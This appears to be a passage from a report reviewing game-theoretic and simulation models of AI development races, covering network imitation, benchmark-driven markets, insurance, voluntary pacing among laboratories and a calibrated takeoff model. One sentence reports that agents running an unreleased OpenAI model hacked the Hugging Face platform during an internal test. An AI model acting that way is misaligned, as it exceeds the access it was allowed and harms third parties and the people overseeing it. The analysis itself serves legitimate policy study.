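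Firms in both models have a reason to prevent harms that buyers can observe or that cost the seller money. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a safer product earns more, and in Tsoy's, agencies lose money when accidents happen. If buyers couldn't see a harm, or if it fell on somebody else, the firms wouldn't have this reason to prevent it. The firms in Laufer and colleagues' model would then do no safety work without a rule, as long as safety work didn't also make performance cheaper. With no safety work to cut, even a weak minimum for the specialist would increase safety, but the firms would no longer profit from the rule.

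Safety rules therefore seem most likely to backfire when they target faults that customers notice, such as wrong summaries of doctors' notes. The risk of backfiring is a much weaker objection to rules against harm to outsiders. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and neither main model includes rival providers. A provider racing for a single large prize would have another reason to leave safety work to its customers.

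## Simulated developers on networks and in markets

In most of the models so far, developers have the same abilities and any developer can meet any other. Real developers compete in different markets, and a few have far more rivals and imitators than the rest. Researchers can study such an uneven population with an agent-based simulation.

### The repeated race on a network

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* takes the repeated race, in which each developer bears its own risk, and changes who meets whom. A link between two developers means that they race each other and can copy each other. The researchers compared three arrangements:

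- In a fully mixed population, each of 100 developers has a link to all the others.
- On a square lattice, each of 1,024 developers has links to its four nearest neighbours.
- In a scale-free network, 1,000 developers have four links on average, but the links are very unequal. Developers with twice as many links are about eight times rarer, so most have only two or three while a few hubs have dozens.

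The scale-free networks grow one developer at a time, in one of two ways. In the first, newcomers tend to link to developers that already have many links. In the second, a newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends, which creates many triangles of mutual rivals.

Every developer is either always safe or always unsafe. One step of the simulation goes like this:

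1. Each developer races each of its neighbours and adds up its payoffs.
2. The program picks one developer at random, and then one of that developer's neighbours.
3. The developer compares the two totals and copies the neighbour or not, according to the copying formula introduced earlier, with β = 1.

On the scale-free networks, a run lasts 10 million steps, and each result is an average over 250 runs.

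Hubs matter because a developer's earnings are added up across all its links. In the short race at a private risk (p_r) of 0.6, two safe developers earn 50 each, two unsafe ones earn 30 each, and an unsafe developer earns 60 against a safe one, which earns nothing. In a fully mixed population, unsafe developers therefore always earn more, and safety dies out. On a network, however, a safe hub with 40 links, half of them to safe developers, earns 20 × 50 = 1,000. An unsafe neighbour with four links, three of them to safe developers, earns 3 × 60 + 30 = 210. If the program picks that neighbour and the hub, the neighbour will almost certainly copy the hub.

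As its neighbours turn safe, the hub's total rises to 2,000. An unsafe hub undermines itself instead. It earns 2,400 while all its neighbours are safe, but they copy it, and its total falls to 1,200. At p_r = 0.2, two unsafe developers earn 60 each, so an unsafe hub surrounded by imitators would still earn 2,400 and hubs would spread risk-taking. (These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not output from the simulation.)

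The simulated short races fit this account. The lattice made almost no difference, apart from a little safe development near the top of the dilemma zone. In scale-free networks, safe development persisted over a much wider range of risks in that zone, especially when the network had many triangles. The improvement was largest near the top of the zone, but unsafe development still prevailed near the bottom, so the case for regulation remained. Outside the dilemma zone, developers mostly did what was best for the group, as they had in the fully mixed population.

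In a long race, developers in the original model could be safer than was best for their total payoff. Scale-free networks mostly removed this problem by encouraging unsafe development, but they occasionally encouraged it even where safety would have produced a higher payoff.

Most of the benefit disappears if each developer's total is divided by its number of links, which the researchers interpret as a cost of maintaining each link. In the example above, the unsafe neighbour would then score 52.5 and the safe hub 25, or at most 50, so the neighbour would have no reason to copy the hub. The result therefore depends on whether imitators judge a company that competes in ten markets by its total success or by its average success per market.

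### Holding a few hubs to safety

The researchers also made some developers always act safely, starting with the hubs, the developers with the most links. In the dilemma zone of the short race, at p_r = 0.5, unsafe development fell sharply as the hubs were made safe. It fell less when the best-connected mid-sized developers followed, and then levelled off. Starting with those mid-sized developers and leaving the hubs until last did not produce the same sharp fall.

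At a risk of p_r = 0.1, where the group earns more from unsafe development, making the hubs permanently safe reduced unsafe development only gradually. A regulator that did not know the risk could therefore require a few central developers to be safe while losing fairly little innovation. In a fully mixed population, making 10% of developers permanently safe hardly affected the others.

The long race was much more sensitive to permanently safe developers. In most runs, a single one (0.1% of the population) made everyone safe if it occupied the largest hub. This happened both at p_r = 0.3, where safety was better for the group, and at p_r = 0.1, where it was not.

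Regulating only the most influential firms would be cheaper than regulating everybody, but the experiment assumes that a safe hub can never go bankrupt or abandon safety, even though one surrounded by unsafe rivals earns almost nothing in a short race. A real firm would need a binding rule or outside money to stay safe until others copied it. Giving the permanently safe hubs extra speed or a very large payoff improved outcomes only slightly more.

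A network of 1,000 developers could resemble the many companies that build AI applications, but fewer than ten large developers work at the frontier, too few to form a scale-free network. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* recommends studying the real network before regulating, and suggests making networks more unequal to ease the race. This last suggestion goes further than the evidence, because it would help little if imitators compared average success instead of total success.

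### A market built around test scores

Developers in the network race can see exactly how well their neighbours are doing. In real markets, users and investors often rely on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. A developer may then work on whatever raises its scores, even if users need something else.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate such a market for 40 months. It has six developers, one evaluator that runs the benchmarks, one news outlet, one regulator, four types of funder (venture capital, corporations, governments and foundations) and 51 groups of users. Each developer has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Every month has the same order:

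1. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and their abilities improve accordingly.
2. The evaluator tests the systems and publishes the scores.
3. Developers use the scores to revise their guesses about what each benchmark rewards.
4. Incidents such as security breaches occur at random, and the news outlet reports on the month.
5. Users stay or switch, the regulator decides whether to intervene, and funders distribute money.

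In the simulation, funding and regulation affect developers from the following month. In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in one month after a critical incident. The regulator ordered an audit five months later, and by the end of the run the developer had recovered to about 68% of the market.

The benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than users do. By the end of the simulation, safety makes up about 22% of what users need but only about 15% of what the benchmarks measure. A developer that optimizes for benchmark scores will do less for safety than its users want.

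Benchmark organisers sometimes keep the questions secret so that developers cannot prepare for them too closely. Dave and colleagues tested whether secrecy brings scores closer to users' experience by measuring the gap between a system's published score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs best match the benchmark.

Secrecy can widen this gap between score and satisfaction if the secret questions test a different mix of skills. Suppose a system scores 0.7 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge, and a medical benchmark gives knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20%. The system's score is 0.54. If knowledge gets only 60% of the weight in the secret version, the score rises to 0.58, although the system is no better for doctors. If doctors' satisfaction is 0.52, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.06.

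When all 13 benchmarks in the simulation went from public to secret, the gap shrank on ten and widened on the three that tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. On each of those three, it widened in all ten pairs of runs. This consistent pattern disappeared when secrecy delayed the scores but left the mix of skills unchanged.

### Language models against fixed rules

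Language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in the ten pairs of runs just described. Dave and colleagues also ran a version in which simple rules replaced the models. After a critical incident, for example, a rule-based developer moves 12 percentage points of its budget from research to safety, and the effect fades over the following months. Users and the news outlet follow rules in both versions.

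The two versions agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. The rule-based developers could not see which benchmarks were secret, so reasoning about secrecy probably did not cause the result. But both versions calculate scores the same way, so their agreement does not test that calculation. In the rule-based runs, secrecy barely altered what developers built, and at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights.

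The choice of language model affected how much simulated developers spent on safety. Across the secrecy conditions, developers played by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 put about 20–24% of their budgets into safety, compared with 26–30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26–32% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Incidents came up in about 62% of Sonnet's monthly plans, 33% of Opus's and 21% of GPT-5.5's. These comparisons rest on only three matched runs per condition. Still, if a researcher used a single language model to predict how much safety work firms would do, the result might reflect that model's tendencies.

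Results can also change when a run is repeated. In one run, the researchers suddenly raised the abilities of the open-source developer and told the others that it had released a cheap, powerful model. Four of the other five developers then raised their research share by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three repeats, the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4.

### What the regulator changed

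The simulated regulator can request voluntary commitments, publish warnings, require disclosure, order audits, impose sanctions and open emergency investigations. An audit makes a developer's research 15% less productive for three months but cannot block a product. A sanction also slows research, reduces funding by 10% and lowers the chance of an incident by a quarter while it lasts.

Dave and colleagues removed the regulator from some runs to see how this affected market concentration. The effect was small or changed direction from run to run, so they drew no conclusion. Removing incidents had a clearer effect, raising the leading developer's final market share to 78–82%, compared with 59–74% in the matching runs.

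This does not show that regulation is ineffective, because market concentration is a poor measure of safety and the test left out most of what makes regulation work in the earlier models, where developers behave safely because they expect a penalty if they don't. The language-model developers' instructions have no section on the regulator's actions, so these developers learn of an intervention only through its effects, and a warning that carries no penalty could hardly change their plans. Rule-based developers do respond, by moving 2 percentage points of their budget to safety for each recent intervention against them, up to a limit of 6. But a modeller chose those numbers, so a simulation that used them would show regulation increasing safety spending only because the rule requires it.

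Testing deterrence would require telling developers, before they set their budgets, the rules, the penalties and the chance of being caught. The paper outlines one such study, in which a developer promises a level of safety spending and the regulator checks later. The researchers have not run it.

### Insurance as a price on risk

Insurers could also make unsafe development more expensive by charging careless developers higher premiums. Neither simulation includes insurers, so the following arithmetic adds liability insurance to the short race to work out what they would have to do.

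Suppose the law makes developers pay for harm to outsiders, and a setback does 75 units of harm, measured per round like the payoffs. A setback also destroys the developer's earnings, so a developer without insurance could not pay, and liability alone would do little to deter it. Compulsory insurance solves this because the developer pays the premium before any setback. At p_r = 0.6, a break-even insurer would charge an unsafe developer 0.6 × 75 = 45 per round and a safe one nothing.

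A safe developer earns 50 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. The table shows what an unsafe developer earns under different kinds of insurance.

| Insurance | Average premium | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 30 | Skipping safety is always better |
| Covers all harm, and the insurer recognises every unsafe developer | 45 | 15 | −15 | Safety is always better |
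| Covers all harm, and the insurer recognises half of them | 22.5 | 37.5 | 7.5 | Coordination game that favours safety |
| Covers only 25 of the 75, and the insurer recognises every unsafe developer | 15 | 45 | 15 | Coordination game that favours skipping safety |

The third row assumes that almost every developer is safe, so the insurer can charge those that look safe almost nothing. In a mostly unsafe industry, the insurer would have to charge developers that look safe much more to cover the unsafe ones it had failed to recognise, so a developer would save little by becoming safe. If the insurer could not tell developers apart, everyone would pay the same premium and nobody would have a reason to change.

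The limit on insurance cover matters most for catastrophes. If a disaster could cost more than insurers can pay, premiums would reflect only the part insurers expected to pay, and developers could still ignore the rest.

Insurance can also make a race more dangerous. If a developer insured its own winnings instead of harm to others, and the insurer charged every developer the same premium, a setback would no longer cost the developer anything. Its gain from skipping safety against a safe rival would then rise from 10 to 100 per round.

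Even perfect liability insurance would not remove the dilemma. With full cover and an insurer that recognised every unsafe developer, safety would become risk dominant above p_r = 0.47, instead of 0.78. But when harm to outsiders is counted, universal safety is better from about p_r = 0.17. The premium makes a developer pay for the harm it may do to outsiders, but not for the prize it takes from a safer rival. Insurance would therefore have to be combined with a fine or a pledge when p_r is between about 0.17 and 0.47.

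### Results that depend on hand-set numbers

Every conclusion about insurance above depends on the assumed harm of 75 and on how well the insurer recognises unsafe developers. A simulation with insurers as agents would need values for both of these and for many other parameters. The general objection to such simulations is that the choice of parameters may determine the result.

The evaluation simulation's formula for incidents contains the factor 1 − 1.5 × the share of the budget spent on safety. Raising that share from 10% to 40% therefore cuts the chance of an incident by about half, before other adjustments and limits. Because the formula assumes that safety spending prevents incidents, the simulation's results can't be evidence that it does. The simulation also assumes that developers direct a fixed 80% of their general research according to what they think benchmarks reward.

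Unusually, Dave and colleagues classify the assumptions behind their main result as fitted to data, loosely supported by evidence or simply chosen. The only one they fitted to data is the three-month delay before scores on secret benchmarks are published, which they took from the release patterns of eight laboratories. They chose the mix of skills in each benchmark themselves, and every score depends on it.

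They reply that the simulation generates hypotheses for others to test and does not predict any real market. Their claims cover only the direction and order of effects, not their size. This limit is reasonable, but the direction of an effect can also depend on numbers set by hand. When they added a test of expert knowledge to the opening set of benchmarks, secrecy no longer widened the gap for clinical or legal reasoning in any rule-based run. When they measured satisfaction only among users who care most about safety, the direction changed for four of the 13 benchmarks.

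The network race has fewer parameters and is easier to check, but its networks, payoffs and copying rule are still assumptions. Calibrating it would require data on which developers compete in which markets and whom they imitate. The dates when companies adopted or dropped similar safety policies could help show who imitates whom, although two companies may change course at the same time because of a new law or a shared customer. Researchers would also need to know whether developers judge a rival by its total success or by its success in each market, since the benefit of hubs depends on this.

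For the evaluation simulation, Dave and colleagues suggest measuring how much users value each ability by asking them to choose between systems with different strengths. Statistical analysis of published scores could show which skills real benchmarks measure. To study regulation, researchers would also need to know how much an audit slows a laboratory and how much safety spending reduces incidents. They can't estimate the effect of safety spending from a public database of incidents unless laboratories also disclose what they spend on safety.

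An insurance model would need records of losses, and almost none exist for rare disasters. Insurers could calibrate premiums for frequent, moderate harms such as data breaches long before they could for catastrophes.

A model with dozens of adjustable numbers can match almost any history, so fitting a simulation to past data would still not be enough. A better test would be to fix the numbers, predict what happens after a new law or a major incident, and compare the prediction with events. Dave and colleagues consider predicting new data the best available standard, but say nobody can yet apply it to their simulation because a system's true abilities and its users' true satisfaction cannot be observed. Until somebody can, a regulator should ask how often a result reverses when the uncertain numbers vary over a plausible range.

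## When rival firms slow down without being forced

In September 2026, the heads of several leading laboratories said that AI development should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for pacing, which means holding capability development to a rate that safety work can match. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk in support.

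A company may want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to go first. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, described each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If that comparison is right, the September statements change little, because assurances alone don't resolve a prisoner's dilemma.

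The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in 2026 that help to judge when rival firms will slow down without being forced. The firms in these models watch each other throughout and can respond, unlike the developers in the one-shot race.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same constant speed. Each can stop at any time but can never restart. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of a disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends only on how far the leading firm has advanced. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps earning from the technology it has.

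In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate α = 0.5 and falls with its rival's progress at a rate β = 0.25. The hazard starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate of 0.4.

If one firm has already stopped, the other can raise its profit at a rate of 0.5 by continuing, but it risks losing everything at a rate equal to the hazard. It therefore stops when the hazard reaches 0.5, at time 4.0.

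If the firms observe each other perfectly, neither goes past that point. Each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too, which ends the danger. If it continued, the extra profit would not be worth the risk even in the best case, where its rival stood still.

This upper limit is not safe. When both firms advance, each one's progress reduces the other's profit, so profits grow at a rate of only α − β = 0.25. The firms would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 0.25, at time 2.3. Between 2.3 and 4.0 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would carry on even if the other stopped. The chance that a disaster has already happened is 31% at time 2.3 and 63% at time 4.0.

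For other kinds of profit, the frontier can stop a little short of the upper limit, but it always gets at least as far as a firm would go if its rival were stuck at the start. In an example where better technology lowers production costs, that lower limit is 0.511 and the upper limit is 0.588.

### When news travels slowly

A laboratory that stopped training larger models might struggle to prove it had. Fudenberg and Koh therefore let news of a stop arrive after a random delay. To isolate the effect of this delay, they set the hazard at a constant 1, which is above α, so two firms that could observe each other would stop immediately. They discount future profits at a rate of 0.1.

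If both firms stop, the outcome is worth 10 times current profit to each. If both race forever, it is worth 1.18 times current profit. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets only 0.74 times current profit, because its profit shrinks as the rival improves and the danger remains.

A firm that stops first therefore needs its rival to notice quickly. If the rival takes more than 15 units of time on average to notice, stopping first is worth less than racing. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, but neither firm can bring it about alone.

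When news arrives faster, both firms eventually stop, although each would prefer the other to stop first. This preference causes only a short delay, because the firm that holds out gains only what it can earn before the news arrives, while both firms lose by continuing. The paper proves, under some further conditions, that the expected overshoot past the upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

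A delay of 15 is very long if the unit is a year. On these numbers, delayed news alone would hardly explain an endless race, and doubt about the rival matters much more.

### Trusting a rival to stop

Two rational firms could still stop even if each thinks the other may be an irrational firm that will never stop, whatever it learns. They could both stop at an agreed time, or one could stop first and rely on the other to follow.

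Agreeing to stop tempts each firm to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how this temptation depends on how quickly firms get that proof.

| Average delay before news | Value of stopping first, if the rival is rational | Value of waiting for proof, if the rival stops as agreed | Chance of a rational rival needed for an agreed stop | Chance needed to stop first |
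|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.19 | 4.12 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 3.24 | 5.45 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.27 | 8.08 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

With an average delay of 2, there are three levels of trust:

- Below 8.7%, trust is low and neither firm ever stops.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, trust is intermediate. Rational firms may stop at once or race forever, since both are equilibria, but neither firm will risk stopping first.
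- Above 17.4%, trust is high. Stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise be likely to hold out, so two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. If each has a 50% chance of being rational, the probability that two rational firms do so is at most 4.4%.

High trust protects only against a failure to coordinate. If each of two firms has a 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one never stops, and one such firm makes disaster certain.

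The table also shows why faster detection can at first make early stopping harder. Let the chance of a rational rival be 8.3%. When news takes 4 units of time, waiting for proof is so dangerous that rational firms will keep to an agreed stop. When it takes 2, waiting is safer and the agreement fails, but news is still too slow for either firm to stop first. Only when it takes 0.5 does stopping first become worthwhile. Between average delays of about 2.3 and 0.56, every equilibrium ends in disaster. (Openness could also raise the danger in the one-shot race, but there it did so by revealing how close the rivals were.)

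The reversal occurs at 8% trust when the hazard is very high and firms are patient, and few executives would put the chance that a rival is rational that low. But with a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, the same formulas put the reversal at trust levels between about 57% and 70%. In that range, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm, and a government that wanted firms to stop early would need to make detection very fast or raise trust as well.

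### What if stopping doesn't end the danger?

*Racing to Ruin* treats development as the source of danger. If existing systems stay dangerous after firms stop improving them, a firm has to live with the hazard either way, and only the increase in hazard counts against going further. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firm then stops when

α ≤ (rate at which the hazard is rising) / (discount rate + hazard).

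Suppose α is 0.5, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard rises by 0.3 per unit of time. When the hazard is 0.2, the right-hand side is 1, so the firm stops. When the hazard is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.3, so the firm carries on, because it already expects to lose everything and has little left to protect. Warnings that disaster is likely whatever anyone does could therefore encourage racing.

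The upper limit also depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. If they can restart, the threat of racing again could persuade a rival to stop earlier, but it could also keep a race going past the limit.

### Pausing while safety catches up

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, drop both assumptions. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once it exceeds the threshold, both firms are at risk, and pausing doesn't end the risk until the threshold catches up.

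A firm with the racing strategy always goes at full speed. A firm with the pacing strategy acts according to its position:

- If it is behind its rival, it races to catch up.
- If it is ahead, it either lets the rival catch up, perhaps after racing a little further, or races on when waiting would cost too much.
- If the two are level and below the threshold, it races up to the threshold and then advances with it at speed g.
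- If the two are level and above the threshold, it pauses until safety catches up, unless safety is too far behind.

To compare joint pacing with joint racing, start both firms level on the threshold with a current profit of 1. Let r be the discount rate and λ a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms pace, their capabilities rise at rate g, their profits grow at rate g(α − β), and there is no danger. Each firm's discounted profit is

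P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as the discount rate does:

R = 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

P is at least as large as R when r − g(α − β) is no larger than r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the risk from racing together, and the right-hand side is the extra profit growth. With α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, joint pacing is better when the hazard is above 0.05, which is about a 5% chance of disaster per year if time is measured in years. If r is 0.15 and the hazard is 0.10, pacing is worth 10 to each firm and racing is worth 6.7.

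### What each firm would do

The comparison shows which outcome both firms prefer, but not which strategies are equilibria. Two cutoffs determine that.

Pacing is an equilibrium when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the same threshold as in the comparison. This result depends on firms being able to observe each other. A firm that starts to race can always get at least R, because its rival cannot go any faster. If the rival sees this at once and races too, the firm gets exactly R, so it stops pacing only if R is larger than P.

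Racing is an equilibrium when λ is at most (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 here. Suppose a firm has a small lead at the safety threshold and its rival always races. If the firm slowed to speed g, it would avoid the hazard until the rival caught up, but it would give up profit growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's progress would hurt the firm either way, so the condition does not depend on β.

| Constant hazard | What both firms prefer | Equilibria |
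|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Pacing | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing | Pacing, but not racing |

In the middle region, the firms face a coordination problem instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a numerical example with other parameters, the leader earns 0.345, relative to its current profit, by racing at once. If it slows down, it earns 0.340 when the rival catches up and keeps racing, while the same formulas give 0.370 when the rival catches up and then slows down too. Slowing down is therefore a good choice for the leader only if it expects the rival to slow down after catching up.

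Public statements could help create that expectation. But a firm that planned to race would also benefit if its rivals slowed down, so a firm's praise for pacing is weak evidence that it plans to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but observes that he is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. A firm would be more persuasive if its rivals could see it give up something valuable.

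Faster safety research makes pacing easier. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one cutoff from 0.05 to 0.02 and the other from 0.15 to 0.06. If the hazard instead rises with distance above the threshold, the paper replaces λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as racing firms do.

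With a hazard of 0.10 and the other numbers above, two firms that are level with each other will pause only if safety needs less than about 3.2 years to catch up. If it needs longer, they prefer to race, because they would face the hazard throughout the pause and earn less than by racing. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is within this limit, though nobody has measured these parameters for real laboratories.

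### Work that rivals cannot see

AI labs usually have internal models more capable than those they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see only what a firm has deployed, so a firm can race in secret for the whole lag. By the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close, because neither can exceed full speed.

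With the numbers above, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.06 | 1.0 year |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any lag |

Hidden work can create a prisoner's dilemma that doesn't exist when firms can see each other's work. At a hazard of 0.06 and a lag of two years, both firms would prefer to pace together, but each would gain by racing in secret. At high hazards, firms keep pacing however long the lag, because each would rather stay safe even if its rival raced later.

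Musk's version of a slowdown would not solve this problem. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, rivals would know less about their progress.

In the model, undeployed systems are harmless. That is hard to accept after July 2026, when, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model hacked the Hugging Face platform during an internal test. If internal models are dangerous, a secret race puts everyone at risk before rivals know about it. The racing firm would also face that risk before it earned anything, which might deter it a little.

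To address the problem of verification, Amodei mainly proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic has committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Fudenberg and Koh agree that such evaluators could shorten or remove the lag, but only if rivals learn what the evaluators see. An evaluator that reported safety incidents but kept the pace of internal research confidential would not shorten the lag.

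Karpf doubts that voluntary evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, oversee banks because the law requires it. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of their pay may soon apply for a job there. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. As in other audits that developers pay for, the evaluator's income depends on the company it evaluates, so a rival deciding whether to continue its own slowdown may not believe the results.

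### More firms and an uncertain hazard

Both models have two firms, while the frontier has several. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more firms if they observe each other perfectly, because each one that stops knows that the rest will see it and respond. Trust is harder to extend to more firms. If each firm has a 90% chance of being rational, the chance that all of them are is 81% for two firms and 59% for five. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that opponents of an American slowdown argue that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. If they are right, an arrangement among American firms would leave out important rivals.

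The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know the hazard and agree on the safety threshold, but real firms might not. If one firm estimated the hazard at 0.10 and the other at 0.04, the first would want to pace and the second would race, even if each trusted the other completely and could see everything the other did. Evaluators who could give firms a shared estimate of the hazard might therefore help as much as those who measure speed.

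In the model, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, but Amodei's own argument suggests that the rate depends on their choices. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because AI systems were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of capable ones. If safety research needs advanced systems to study, holding back capabilities too early would slow that research too. The rate would also depend on how much firms spent on safety during a pause, which the model leaves out.

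### Losses to everyone else

Firms in these models fear a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about social losses. But if they don't, the lower cutoff is a poor guide to what is safe. At a hazard of 0.04, both firms would still choose to race, even though ten years of racing carries a 33% chance of disaster. Counting harm to outsiders could reverse that preference, as in the repeated race.

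The two models therefore help predict when firms will slow down by choice, but they can't show that a government should accept the pace the firms choose. Below the lower cutoff, better monitoring and more trust would not help, because neither firm wants to slow down. A government would have to change the payoffs with fines or liability, or limit development directly.

### Would pacing protect the leading firms?

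Smaller companies object that a slowdown would preserve today's ranking of AI developers. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI, told NPR that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He said a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that rivals who were locked out would have to sell themselves to a market leader or close.

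This is a strong objection to freezing everyone, but the pacing strategy limits only firms at the frontier and lets those behind race until they catch up. With g at 0.5, the leader keeps moving at half speed, so a firm that needs six months at full speed to reach the leader's present position would catch up in a year. A rule based on this model would apply to capabilities near the safety threshold and leave weaker developers alone. Leading firms might like that rule much less than a general slowdown.

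The model doesn't settle the question, though, because it leaves out new entrants, development costs and consumers. In reality, a requirement to host evaluators could be a small expense for Anthropic but a serious one for a start-up. And without consumers, the model can't be used to weigh slower improvements or higher prices against a lower risk of disaster.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of an illegal deal to slow development, NPR reported. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

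Firms in the model need no contract, because each sets its pace in response to what it sees the other do. But in the middle region they have to move from one equilibrium to another, which may require them to talk to each other. A government could reduce the need for private talks by publishing the safety threshold and requiring firms near it to disclose their internal progress. Amodei also prefers regulation that covers every American frontier company, partly because it would bind those that refuse to cooperate.

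## A calibrated race: laboratories under an accord and states under a treaty

Fudenberg and Koh worked out when two rival firms would choose to slow down, but not how much danger a race adds if they don't. The economist Li Gan tries to estimate that added danger in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three laboratories during the most dangerous stretch of AI development. The figures describe a scenario, not a forecast, and are useful mainly for comparing the causes of the race and the rules that might slow it.

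### From compute to catastrophe

The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time in between the takeoff period. It works like this:

1. Each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. The laboratory divides it between serving customers, research into stronger models, and safety research.
2. Capability grows with the square root of the compute spent on research, so four times the compute makes progress twice as fast. Better AI also helps with the research, which is ten times as productive at the end of the period as at the start.
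3. Safety research builds up knowledge. A year of it, using 5% of a laboratory's compute, cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64%.
4. Half of the hazard at full speed comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. The other half comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability.

A catastrophe at any laboratory leaves all of them with nothing. If there is none, each laboratory keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. Finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. A laboratory that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish at the same time wins it 55% of the time.

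Slowing down gives safety research more time before each stage, but it also lengthens the exposure to risk at each stage. In the baseline, the extra safety knowledge outweighs the added exposure. Because compute keeps growing, developers must cut research sharply to gain much time. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.

### Two reasons to race

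Each laboratory chooses one share of its compute to put into research for the whole period. In the baseline equilibrium, all three choose half, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would hold them all to the share that maximizes their joint payoff. That share is 0.06%, which stretches the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 5.8%.

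If one racing laboratory delayed its finish by a month, the lower hazard would raise every laboratory's expected payoff by about 2.75%. But that laboratory would also lose 0.25% from later profits and 2.5% from a lower chance of winning the prize, so it would gain nothing overall. If all three laboratories waited a month, each would gain about 8.25% from the lower hazard and lose only the 0.25%, because their positions in the race would not change.

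A laboratory thus has two reasons not to wait alone. It would bear the whole burden of waiting while its rivals shared the benefit, which Gan calls the hazard externality. It would also fall behind in the contest for the prize. The next table shows what happens when only one reason applies.

| Reasons to race | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
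| Contest only (each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds) | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only (speed doesn't affect who wins the prize) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

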